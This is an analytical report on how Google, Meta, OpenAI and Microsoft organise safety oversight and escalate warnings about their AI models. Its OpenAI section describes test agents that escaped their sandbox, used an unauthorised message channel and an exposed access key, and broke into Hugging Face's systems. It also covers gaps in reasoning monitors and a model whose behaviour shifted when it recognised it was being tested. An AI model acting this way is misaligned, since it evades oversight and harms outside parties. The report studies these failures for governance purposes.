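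On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the reporters that the division had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It had not appeared by 9 April. The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had examined the model.

Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google said that the model was still a "preview" and that a fuller technical report would follow when the final version became generally available. It also said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family".

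The dispute is therefore partly about whether a preview counts as a public release. People could use this preview through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits, and Google was also offering the model widely to American college students. With access that wide, calling the model a preview rather than a release made little difference to the risk to users. A report published with the final version also comes too late to help anyone decide whether to use the preview.

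Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, offered two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users. The first explanation contradicts the spokesperson's statement that testing took place before release, unless Google had finished only some of the tests by then.

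Neither explanation involves a gap between the model division and the product divisions, though such a gap is possible. The people running AI Studio might have set a launch date without asking whether the card was ready, or each side might have expected the other to publish it. But Google DeepMind developed the model and its spokesperson answered for both the testing and the missing card, which suggests that one division was responsible for both. Google also based its defence on the stage of release. No public evidence shows who set the launch date, when Launch Review or any other body saw the test results, or whether anyone objected. The available evidence is too limited to blame the division of responsibility, and it points more towards a deliberate publication policy.

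Version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, treated a preview as something less than a full release, like Google's defence. It required a governance body to approve the safety case of a model at a critical level before "general availability", which excluded releases with significant restrictions on users or uses. A preview could therefore have reached a large audience before that approval was due. Nothing shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a critical level.

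Google's safety documentation has since become much longer. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, on how it had applied the framework to its next flagship model. The blogger Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google produced a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for that model. He welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant, and he noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

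Google also tightened its rules for previews in version 3.1. It commits to assess a new frontier model before the model's first external release, and a preview open to the public would be too large for the exemption. Google does not commit to a date for publishing the results.

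## Meta: central responsibility teams moved into product groups

In 2024 Google moved responsible-AI specialists from its research arm into the division that trains its models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began a similar change in 2022. It went further than Google by closing two responsibility teams, sending most of their members to other parts of the company and later giving product teams more power to approve their own launches.

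### From central teams to product groups

Until June 2022 Meta had a central AI organisation, led by Jerome Pesenti, that developed AI for the company's products. The Responsible AI team had started there. On 2 June, Meta (2022) announced that product groups would take over the AI systems they used. The teams working on recommendations, advertising and user protection moved to product engineering, and Responsible AI joined the Social Impact team. Pesenti left the company that month.

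Pesenti had concluded that a central organisation made it hard to build AI deeply into products. In the announcement's words, the "last mile proves to be too far" for the teams that have to use the technology. Meta also created a leadership group under Joelle Pineau, one of the heads of its research laboratory, to evaluate progress in AI across the company, but did not announce a similar group to compare risks.

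Three months later Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which a vice president, Margaret Stewart, had founded in 2018 to help product teams find possible harms to society. The team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, and consulted users, academics and outside privacy experts. According to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022), most of them would move to other roles, but some had no guarantee of a job. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims. The company had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned that teams would shrink. It therefore seems more likely that Meta closed the team to save money than because of any theory about where safety staff should work.

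In November 2023, Meta also split up its Responsible AI team. Some members moved to the generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. A spokesperson said the move would "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies". Meta added that the staff would continue to support company-wide work on responsible AI.

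There is a good case for moving responsibility specialists into product groups, because engineers make many of the choices that shape a language model's behaviour, such as which examples to train it on, long before anyone reviews the finished product. A specialist who works with them can point out a fault while it is still easy to fix. A central reviewer who finds the same fault a week before launch has to ask for a delay, and may not understand the model well enough to persuade the product group.

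Meta's central team also seems to have had little influence before the move. ITPro cites earlier reports that the team had "little autonomy" and struggled with bureaucracy, and that a restructuring earlier in 2023 had left it a "shell of a team". Moving its members into the group that builds the products may have given them more authority, even though they lost their own team.

The main argument against moving responsibility staff into product groups is that they would then work for managers with products to launch. Interview studies of responsible-AI staff, discussed later, have examined how hard it can be to object from that position.

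Dispersing responsibility staff can also leave a company without a shared view of risk, unless someone is assigned to pass warnings between teams. Meta promised that company-wide work would continue, which could have preserved some of this communication, but it did not explain who would organise it. It also has not published a comparison of its products before and after the change.

### Product teams take over most risk reviews

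Dispersing the specialists did not by itself remove central checks on launches. For years, human reviewers evaluated new features for privacy risks, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content, and product teams could not release an update until these reviewers approved it. The reviewers had something close to the authority to stop a launch, which is more than published accounts establish for Microsoft's champions or Google's risk experts.

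Meta began to change this in the spring of 2025. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements before launch.

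People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those where the product team wants more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort its products by risk, but a champion still reviews each impact assessment.

Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Both accounts could be accurate, since an area like youth safety includes many trivial changes. Someone still has to recognise which changes are trivial, and the system's main evidence is what the product team writes in the questionnaire.

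Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubted that product teams would assess their own products' risks well. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. An anonymous former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

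Others saw advantages. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said that automated systems could reduce duplicated work if people checked them. Her point is reasonable, because reviewers who no longer have to examine hundreds of minor changes may have more time for dangerous ones.

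Meta also audits the decisions that its automated system makes without human review. An audit can show whether the system is too lenient, and a large set of completed questionnaires might give the centre a better record of what its divisions are doing. But an audit after launch comes too late to prevent it, and Allyn and Bond do not report how many decisions Meta checks or how many it finds to be wrong.

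The plan's one exception was the European Union, where Meta left decisions about products and user data with its European headquarters in Ireland. EU law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly, so European users may have kept protections that users elsewhere lost.

### Chatbot rules that three departments approved

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

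Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but allowed compliments on a child's attractiveness. They also let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and a false story about a living person's health if the story included a disclaimer.

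According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the new version.

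In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticised the company for leaving the rules in place until they became public. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023. By Horwitz's account, Meta corrected the rules shortly before publication, but only because a journalist had asked about them.

The case is strong evidence that approval by several departments is not enough. Unless someone added the passages after the approval, the people who signed already had the objectionable text and did not need better escalation to learn about it. If all three departments had refused to sign, they could presumably have had it changed. According to Stone, Meta already had a policy against sexualised content involving children, so a reviewer who compared the two documents could have found the contradiction.

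It is unclear why nobody corrected it. Lawyers may have looked for legal liability and engineers for rules that contractors could apply, and each group may have assumed that another had thought about children. That would be the false sense of security that the critics of the three lines cited by Schuett warn about. The approvers may also have skimmed a very long document, or read the passages and accepted them. Horwitz does not report who wrote the passages, when each department signed or whether anyone objected.

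The break-up of the Responsible AI team does not fully explain why Meta approved the rules. The chief ethicist, whose job presumably included spotting such problems, approved them too, and a central team might have done the same. A fourth signature from someone with a general interest in the document would probably have added little. A better safeguard might be to make one named person responsible for the effect of chatbots on children, and to give that person time to test the chatbots and the right to refuse approval.

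### Safety staff inside the laboratory

Meta reorganised its AI work again in May 2025, splitting its generative AI staff into a product team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which developed the Llama models. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, each organisation would have "more ownership" and fewer dependencies on other teams. However, teams whose products share a model still have to depend on other teams to some extent for safety.

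The new structure lasted about a month. At the end of June, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI businesses and projects under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and appointed Alexandr Wang as the company's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Wang had run Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, the organisation had four teams by August, and Wang led both the organisation and one of its teams, a research unit that trained models.

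The specialists who test Meta's most capable models now work in Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the first model released under Wang, lists among its authors a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team from the labs and an AI security team. In June 2026 the labs also hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for companies' AI systems, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). These safety staff are embedded in the division that builds the model, not in the product groups that received the Responsible AI team in 2023.

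This arrangement partly restores a company-wide view, because one team can test a model before any product group uses it. Meta added another product group in September 2026, when it created Meta Enterprise Platform to sell its AI agents and models to other businesses (Meta, 2026). Its head, Chirantan Desai, reports directly to Zuckerberg. If Desai wanted to release something that Wang considered unsafe, Zuckerberg is the only person who would clearly have the authority to settle the dispute.

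### Who approves a frontier model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, introduced in April 2026, is the second version of its frontier safety framework. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta names the positions of the people who make the main decisions, which is clearer than Google's reference to an "appropriate governance function".

| Person or group | Role in a frontier release | Position in the company |
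|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Sets the risk level with the Director of Alignment and Risk; approves deployment | Leads Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Director of Alignment and Risk | Runs the risk assessment and the work on safeguards; may be able to approve deployment | Works under the Chief AI Officer |
| Research and product teams, with other reviewers "as needed" | Review the risk that remains after safeguards | Various |
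| Internal governance function | Periodically reviews risk management and product teams' compliance | Not published |
| Board of Directors | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | Top of the company |

Staff first assess a model without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director then rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A high rating means releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe of a kind listed in the framework. Meta may then release it only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A critical rating also restricts further development. It applies if development itself could contribute to such a catastrophe, or if release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

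Meta gives two accounts of who makes the final decision on a release. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director can approve a release, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards. In another, a release requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director cannot block a release that the Chief AI Officer wants under either passage.

Wang holds that post. He also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Alexandr Wang*, a page on Meta's website. The person who approves the model is therefore also responsible for building it, and supervises the official who assesses its risks. Wang also revised the framework while setting up the labs, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. Someone in this position should know the model well and can order a delay, but an executive whose main task is to catch up with competitors has strong reasons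 not to.

Meta is also developing a procedure for employees who think it is breaking the framework to report this confidentially or anonymously, with protection against retaliation. All reports will go to the internal governance function, which is useful, but also to the Chief AI Officer and the Director. An employee with a complaint about either of them may hesitate to use the procedure.

### Muse Spark and its successors

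Muse Spark was the framework's first serious test. Meta rated the model high risk before safeguards because of how well it could help with biological and chemical work. In a June 2026 interview covered by Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), Wang said that the model had set off internal alerts during development and that safeguards are much harder to maintain once a company publishes a model. Meta had published its earlier Llama models for anyone to download, but it kept Muse Spark inside its own products.

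This is some evidence that safety tests influenced a release, but it is limited because keeping the model private also had commercial advantages. Stronger evidence would be a case in which safety tests led Meta to give up a launch it badly wanted, and no such case is public.

Wang and the Director made the main decisions on Muse Spark's risk level. They consulted the Legal, Policy, Risk and Compliance teams, and Meta reports that the process ended with "sign-off" on the risk ratings. The earlier case of the chatbot rules gives reason to question how much this sign-off meant. Meta says the review confirmed that the safeguards met legal and policy requirements, but does not say whether any of these teams could have refused to sign off or had the expertise to question a biological test. Outsiders can also examine the published results. For example, the deployed assistant refused 98% of one set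 of dangerous biology questions, while three competitors' models refused 59% to 95%.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results could mislead everyone who relies on them, from the Director to the board. Meta found signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision.

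Meta launched Muse Spark in early April 2026, but the full report is dated 28 April, so the public could not examine the evidence until after the decision. Meta's next report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, is less informative about who decided. Its governance section is one paragraph long and does not mention the Chief AI Officer, the Director or the other departments. Yet this release arguably needed more scrutiny, because outside developers could now connect the model to their own tools, and Meta could no longer rule out a high risk of cyberattacks before safeguards were applied.

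Meta did respond to the wider release with new tests and safeguards. In one test of whether a model takes harmful actions as an agent, the rate fell from 47.7% for the original Muse Spark to 1.1%. In October it released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, and rated its remaining risk as moderate or lower. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that a full set of safety evaluations was still to come.

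### Reviews that Meta cannot abolish

Frontier models make up a small part of what Meta launches. Everything else goes through a mandatory company-wide risk review, which must show before each launch that the product team has dealt with the risks. If the 2025 plan is still in force, an automated system makes most of these decisions and the product teams check their own compliance, so a product can pass the review without anyone outside its team looking at it.

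Privacy reviews have a firmer legal basis. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, has supervised Meta's handling of personal information since 2012 under an agreement with the company. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that this agreement requires Meta to review its products for privacy. Meta therefore cannot simply stop these reviews, the way it could close the Responsible Innovation team when money was short. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

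The FTC's requirement is relevant to Meta's newest AI products. Muse Wonder can remember details from earlier conversations, and agents that use it may handle people's messages, calendars and private documents. A privacy review should cover who can see this information and how long Meta keeps it, but it would not normally cover whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Meta's main internal check for that risk is still the framework that Wang administers.

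## OpenAI in 2026: warnings that did not reach the people who could act

OpenAI is organised more by specialist teams than by business divisions. Separate teams work on security, safety, alignment (making models do what people intend) and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 therefore did not come from a conflict between a laboratory and a product group, but they are still relevant to visibility, because a warning can get stuck in a specialist team just as it can in a division.

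In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

### Who knew what

The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The last column is an interpretation, since OpenAI does not sort its mistakes into these categories.

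| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders of the later security response | Visibility |
| 27 June | Security responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Judgement |
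| 5–7 July | Responders found a serious break-in to a shared internal service | They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July | Visibility and judgement |
| 8–19 July | Nobody knew that the agents had reached outside systems | Testing continued until an alert on 19 July | Visibility |
| 20–25 July | Responders connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests, then all training and use of the main model involved | None in the decision to stop |

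OpenAI has not said which team noticed the activity in May or whom that team told. If the team told nobody, escalation failed. If it told a manager who took no action, poor judgement was partly to blame. The team may also have lacked the authority to stop the training run on its own.

OpenAI made two related discoveries in the same week. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that on 25 May the company found that a model had used an exposed access key without permission, and that an unreleased model had uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it. Each might have looked like a minor oddity on its own, and it is not known whether the people who found them also knew of the unauthorised messages.

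The decision on 27 June is harder to blame on missing information. The responders had already established that agents in a test were using the message channel and moving through the internal network. Their advice may have seemed reasonable because hacking is expected in a hacking test, and they may not have heard about the events in May. The word "advised" suggests that someone else could have overruled them, though OpenAI does not say who.

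By 5 July, two groups had seen the message channel, but OpenAI reports that neither its existence nor its importance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. One of the groups consisted of security responders, so the information was lost within incident response as well as between specialist teams, and the boundaries between teams alone do not explain the failure.

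Those leaders treated the July break-in as a security fault. Their staff closed the known route, removed the exposed credentials and notified the affected software's supplier. These repairs were sensible but did not address the possibility that the agents would look for another way out. The agents found one on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

The company then missed the break-in itself. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own agents' role on 20 July, about a week after the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

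Once managers understood what had happened, OpenAI ended the active tests, reported the shutdown of all work with the family of models involved by 23 July, and halted training and use of the main model on 25 July. These actions are good evidence that the centre had the authority it needed. On 29 July, however, staff found another version from the same family still running. The centre did not have a complete list of what it needed to halt.

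Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI both "missed" warning signs and "failed to act on" them. Those are different faults, and the record supports both. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but uses "should have" in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day.

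Nobody outside OpenAI has examined the May warning in detail. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini says they studied the period from 7 to 13 July. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the period began on 26 June. Either way, it began too late to show who knew what in May.

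Casar also objected that OpenAI let testing continue after the alerts in both June and July, and that it had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests. If those reports are true, someone chose to reduce what the company could monitor. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* also criticizes OpenAI for publishing none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot explain the decision of 27 June.

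### Two response plans and a gap in monitoring

On 28 May, within days of the first warning, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. The safety plan already covered reports from employees and set out how staff should judge an incident's severity and notify other teams, so OpenAI had a formal route for the May warning.

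Staff may have had difficulty deciding which plan applied. Alignment researchers deal with agents that ignore their instructions, while security staff deal with break-ins to servers. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. In July the staff opened a security incident, and the alignment problem received too little attention.

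CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it publicly. OpenAI responded that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. By Reuters' account, some officials already knew, so better escalation to them would not have been enough to make the episode public.

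OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In this replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted security staff more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates the monitors' abilities because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. A new kind of misconduct might be harder to catch.

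### The remedy: who must respond and who may pause

In August OpenAI announced that it would centralise its incident process. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to the existing safety plan, with four main changes:

- Defined levels of severity will determine when staff must escalate an event. The triggers include attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents.
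- Automated alerts and employees' reports will go through a common process for assessment and escalation.
- The plan will specify which safety, security and other teams must take part.
- It will also set out who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The first three changes mainly concern visibility, while the last concerns authority and resembles later proposals for named decision owners. OpenAI described much of this as work in progress and has not published the names or job titles of the people who hold each right.

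OpenAI announced one firm interim rule. When monitors issue one of the most severe alerts, the system pages security and research staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, a real and suspicious event was not considered reason enough to stop. Under the rule, staff would have to pause once they confirmed that an alert in the most severe category reflected a real event. This is also the clearest stop authority published by any of the four developers discussed so far, because responders do not need an executive's agreement.

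The decision to resume testing on 7 July was arguably the most damaging of the episode. A paused test can become dangerous again if the person who approves the restart does not know why staff paused it. OpenAI also promises clearer rules for restarting tests, but has not published them.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee

Two permanent bodies oversee this process. One is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI safety leaders from different teams. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The group is therefore a central safety function with an advisory role, at least on paper.

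The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit above the company. It oversees leadership's decisions. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* says that the committee can also halt a model's release, but the wiki's fact check found that the cited source did not explicitly state this power.

Neither body could reasonably run a 30-minute response. Their job in an incident is to examine what staff did, question the proposed repairs and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the company. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the break-in on 21 July, it said the board committee was overseeing the review. The company later said its investigation and repairs had gone through its established governance processes, which include both bodies.

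OpenAI has not published when the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee first heard of the warnings from May and June, or how severe an event must be before staff have to tell them. A committee that gets involved only after a public incident is too late to prevent it, though it can improve the response to the next one. The new severity levels could fix this by requiring staff to inform the Safety Advisory Group at one level and the board committee at a higher one.

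### What the new process has done since

After the incident, OpenAI suspended some of its training and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In an update of 18 August, OpenAI said that many tests and training jobs involving its next model, Astra, would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. Teams could not exempt their own projects on the grounds of urgency alone.

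The new process had its first serious test on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the event within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

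In May a warning had led to no action for weeks, while in September one led to a company-wide halt. That halt is much stronger evidence than the replay, because nobody had adjusted the monitors to fit this event. OpenAI had become better at noticing escapes, but the models' isolation had failed again, only weeks after the company announced that it was strengthening that isolation.

OpenAI also announced a framework in September that lets any employee flag possible misalignment for the safety and alignment teams to investigate, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex ones. The framework mainly governs public disclosure, but it could also help internally, because a team that saw something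 odd would have an obvious place to report it before anyone had decided whether it was a security problem.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that keeps track of research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI built it centrally because research jobs are decentralised and change often, and the company did not want to rely on each team to build its own off switch. Any research job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case before it can run.

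Control Room addresses the problem OpenAI discovered on 29 July, when a model was still running after it had supposedly been shut down. It gives the centre a list of jobs and a practical way to stop them. Being able to stop jobs quickly would have made little difference on 27 June, though, because the staff who investigated that day's alert did not think they needed to stop anything.

The standing bodies' role in these newer procedures remains loosely defined. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, models need a safety review at each stage from training to release. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. The word "may" would allow important cases to bypass the group, unless an unpublished rule specifies which ones it must see.

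### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks (summarised in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

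An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the denial but notes that OpenAI did not dispute that it had divided the work by subject.

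Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a team. OpenAI had made a similar arrangement before. When an earlier head of Preparedness left the post in April 2025, a spokesperson said several teams were already sharing the work and the company had placed all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The 2026 change may therefore have been smaller than the headlines implied.

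The specialists' reporting line, more than their name, determines whether they are a central safety function or embedded safety staff. OpenAI's statement supports calling them a central function, while the Financial Times's account suggests something closer to embedded staff. TNW also reports that OpenAI had merged its safety organisation back into research in July, as the previous head of safety left. Jain's independence therefore depends partly on who supervises the head of safety, which OpenAI did not specify in its statement.

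The arguments for and against dividing the work are much the same as at Meta, though TNW adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. Dividing the work by subject could also leave gaps. The July incident involved hacking, but also agents that exceeded their instructions and coordinated without permission. A cybersecurity lead might reasonably leave the last two to someone else, and neither of the other subjects in OpenAI's statement clearly covers them.

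OpenAI still acted on a dangerous result after the reorganisation. In August it determined that Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability and slowed the work. In early October it cancelled the launch of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The cancellation is better evidence than an organisation chart that someone raising safety concerns could stop a launch, but OpenAI has not said whether the decisive objection came from the Preparedness staff, the Safety Advisory Group or senior executives.

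### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the same period OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who worked on its safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the July incident.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It says the dismissals were unrelated to their safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns. It declined to give details, saying it normally keeps employment matters private.

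The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that managers told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

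The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer has legitimate reasons to control information about its models and security, and a researcher with good motives can still break the rules. But OpenAI has not shown what the three disclosed, so outsiders must take its word. All three had recently expressed alarm in public, as Zvi recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. This is some evidence that the company had tolerated open criticism, but it also makes his later dismissal look worse to anyone who already doubts OpenAI's explanation.

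The effect of the dismissals on escalation depends only partly on the true reason for them, because employees decide whether to report a problem based on what they think will happen to them. Wang warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next", and Zvi also expects people to speak less freely. Neither is a neutral observer, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now report fewer problems. Still, three sudden dismissals without a detailed explanation probably had some effect on people doing similar work.

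Automatic alerts offer some protection because they do not depend on employees who may fear for their careers. They cannot replace people who notice problems the monitors were not built to find, such as the team that saw the first signs in May. If Korbak is right that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, OpenAI will depend more on those people.

The researchers addressed the letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. These were suitable recipients, but the researchers had already lost their jobs by then. An earlier independent review of the case might have protected the researchers if the dismissals were unjustified, or made OpenAI's account more credible if they were justified.

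OpenAI says it still plans to bring outside assessors into the company and is finalising contracts with them. Its employees will need written rules on what they may tell those assessors, and someone other than their manager to ask when the rules are unclear.

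## Regional units: Microsoft in India, Danske Bank in Estonia, Toyota in North America

OpenAI's warnings in 2026 got lost between specialist teams. Warnings can get lost in more ways at a company that works in several countries, because headquarters staff may not be able to read local documents or view local computer systems, and regional managers deal with their own customers and regulators. In the AI industry, the main example is a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India in 2022. Investigators have examined two older cases, at Danske Bank and Toyota, in much more detail, and reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much power a regional unit should have.

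### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its search engine, Bing, in India without their knowledge. It did not have approval from the joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI used to review such models before release. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

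Microsoft (2023) described the joint Deployment Safety Board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and models that crossed one needed a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Staff documented in detail the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then did its own review of the model inside a finished product. The joint board's procedures dated from 2021, before the India test.

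That description contains no exception for small trials. Members of the public were using the model, so the test seems to fall within the board's remit. Microsoft also listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. Both statements can be true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 for its full release after people in India had used it.

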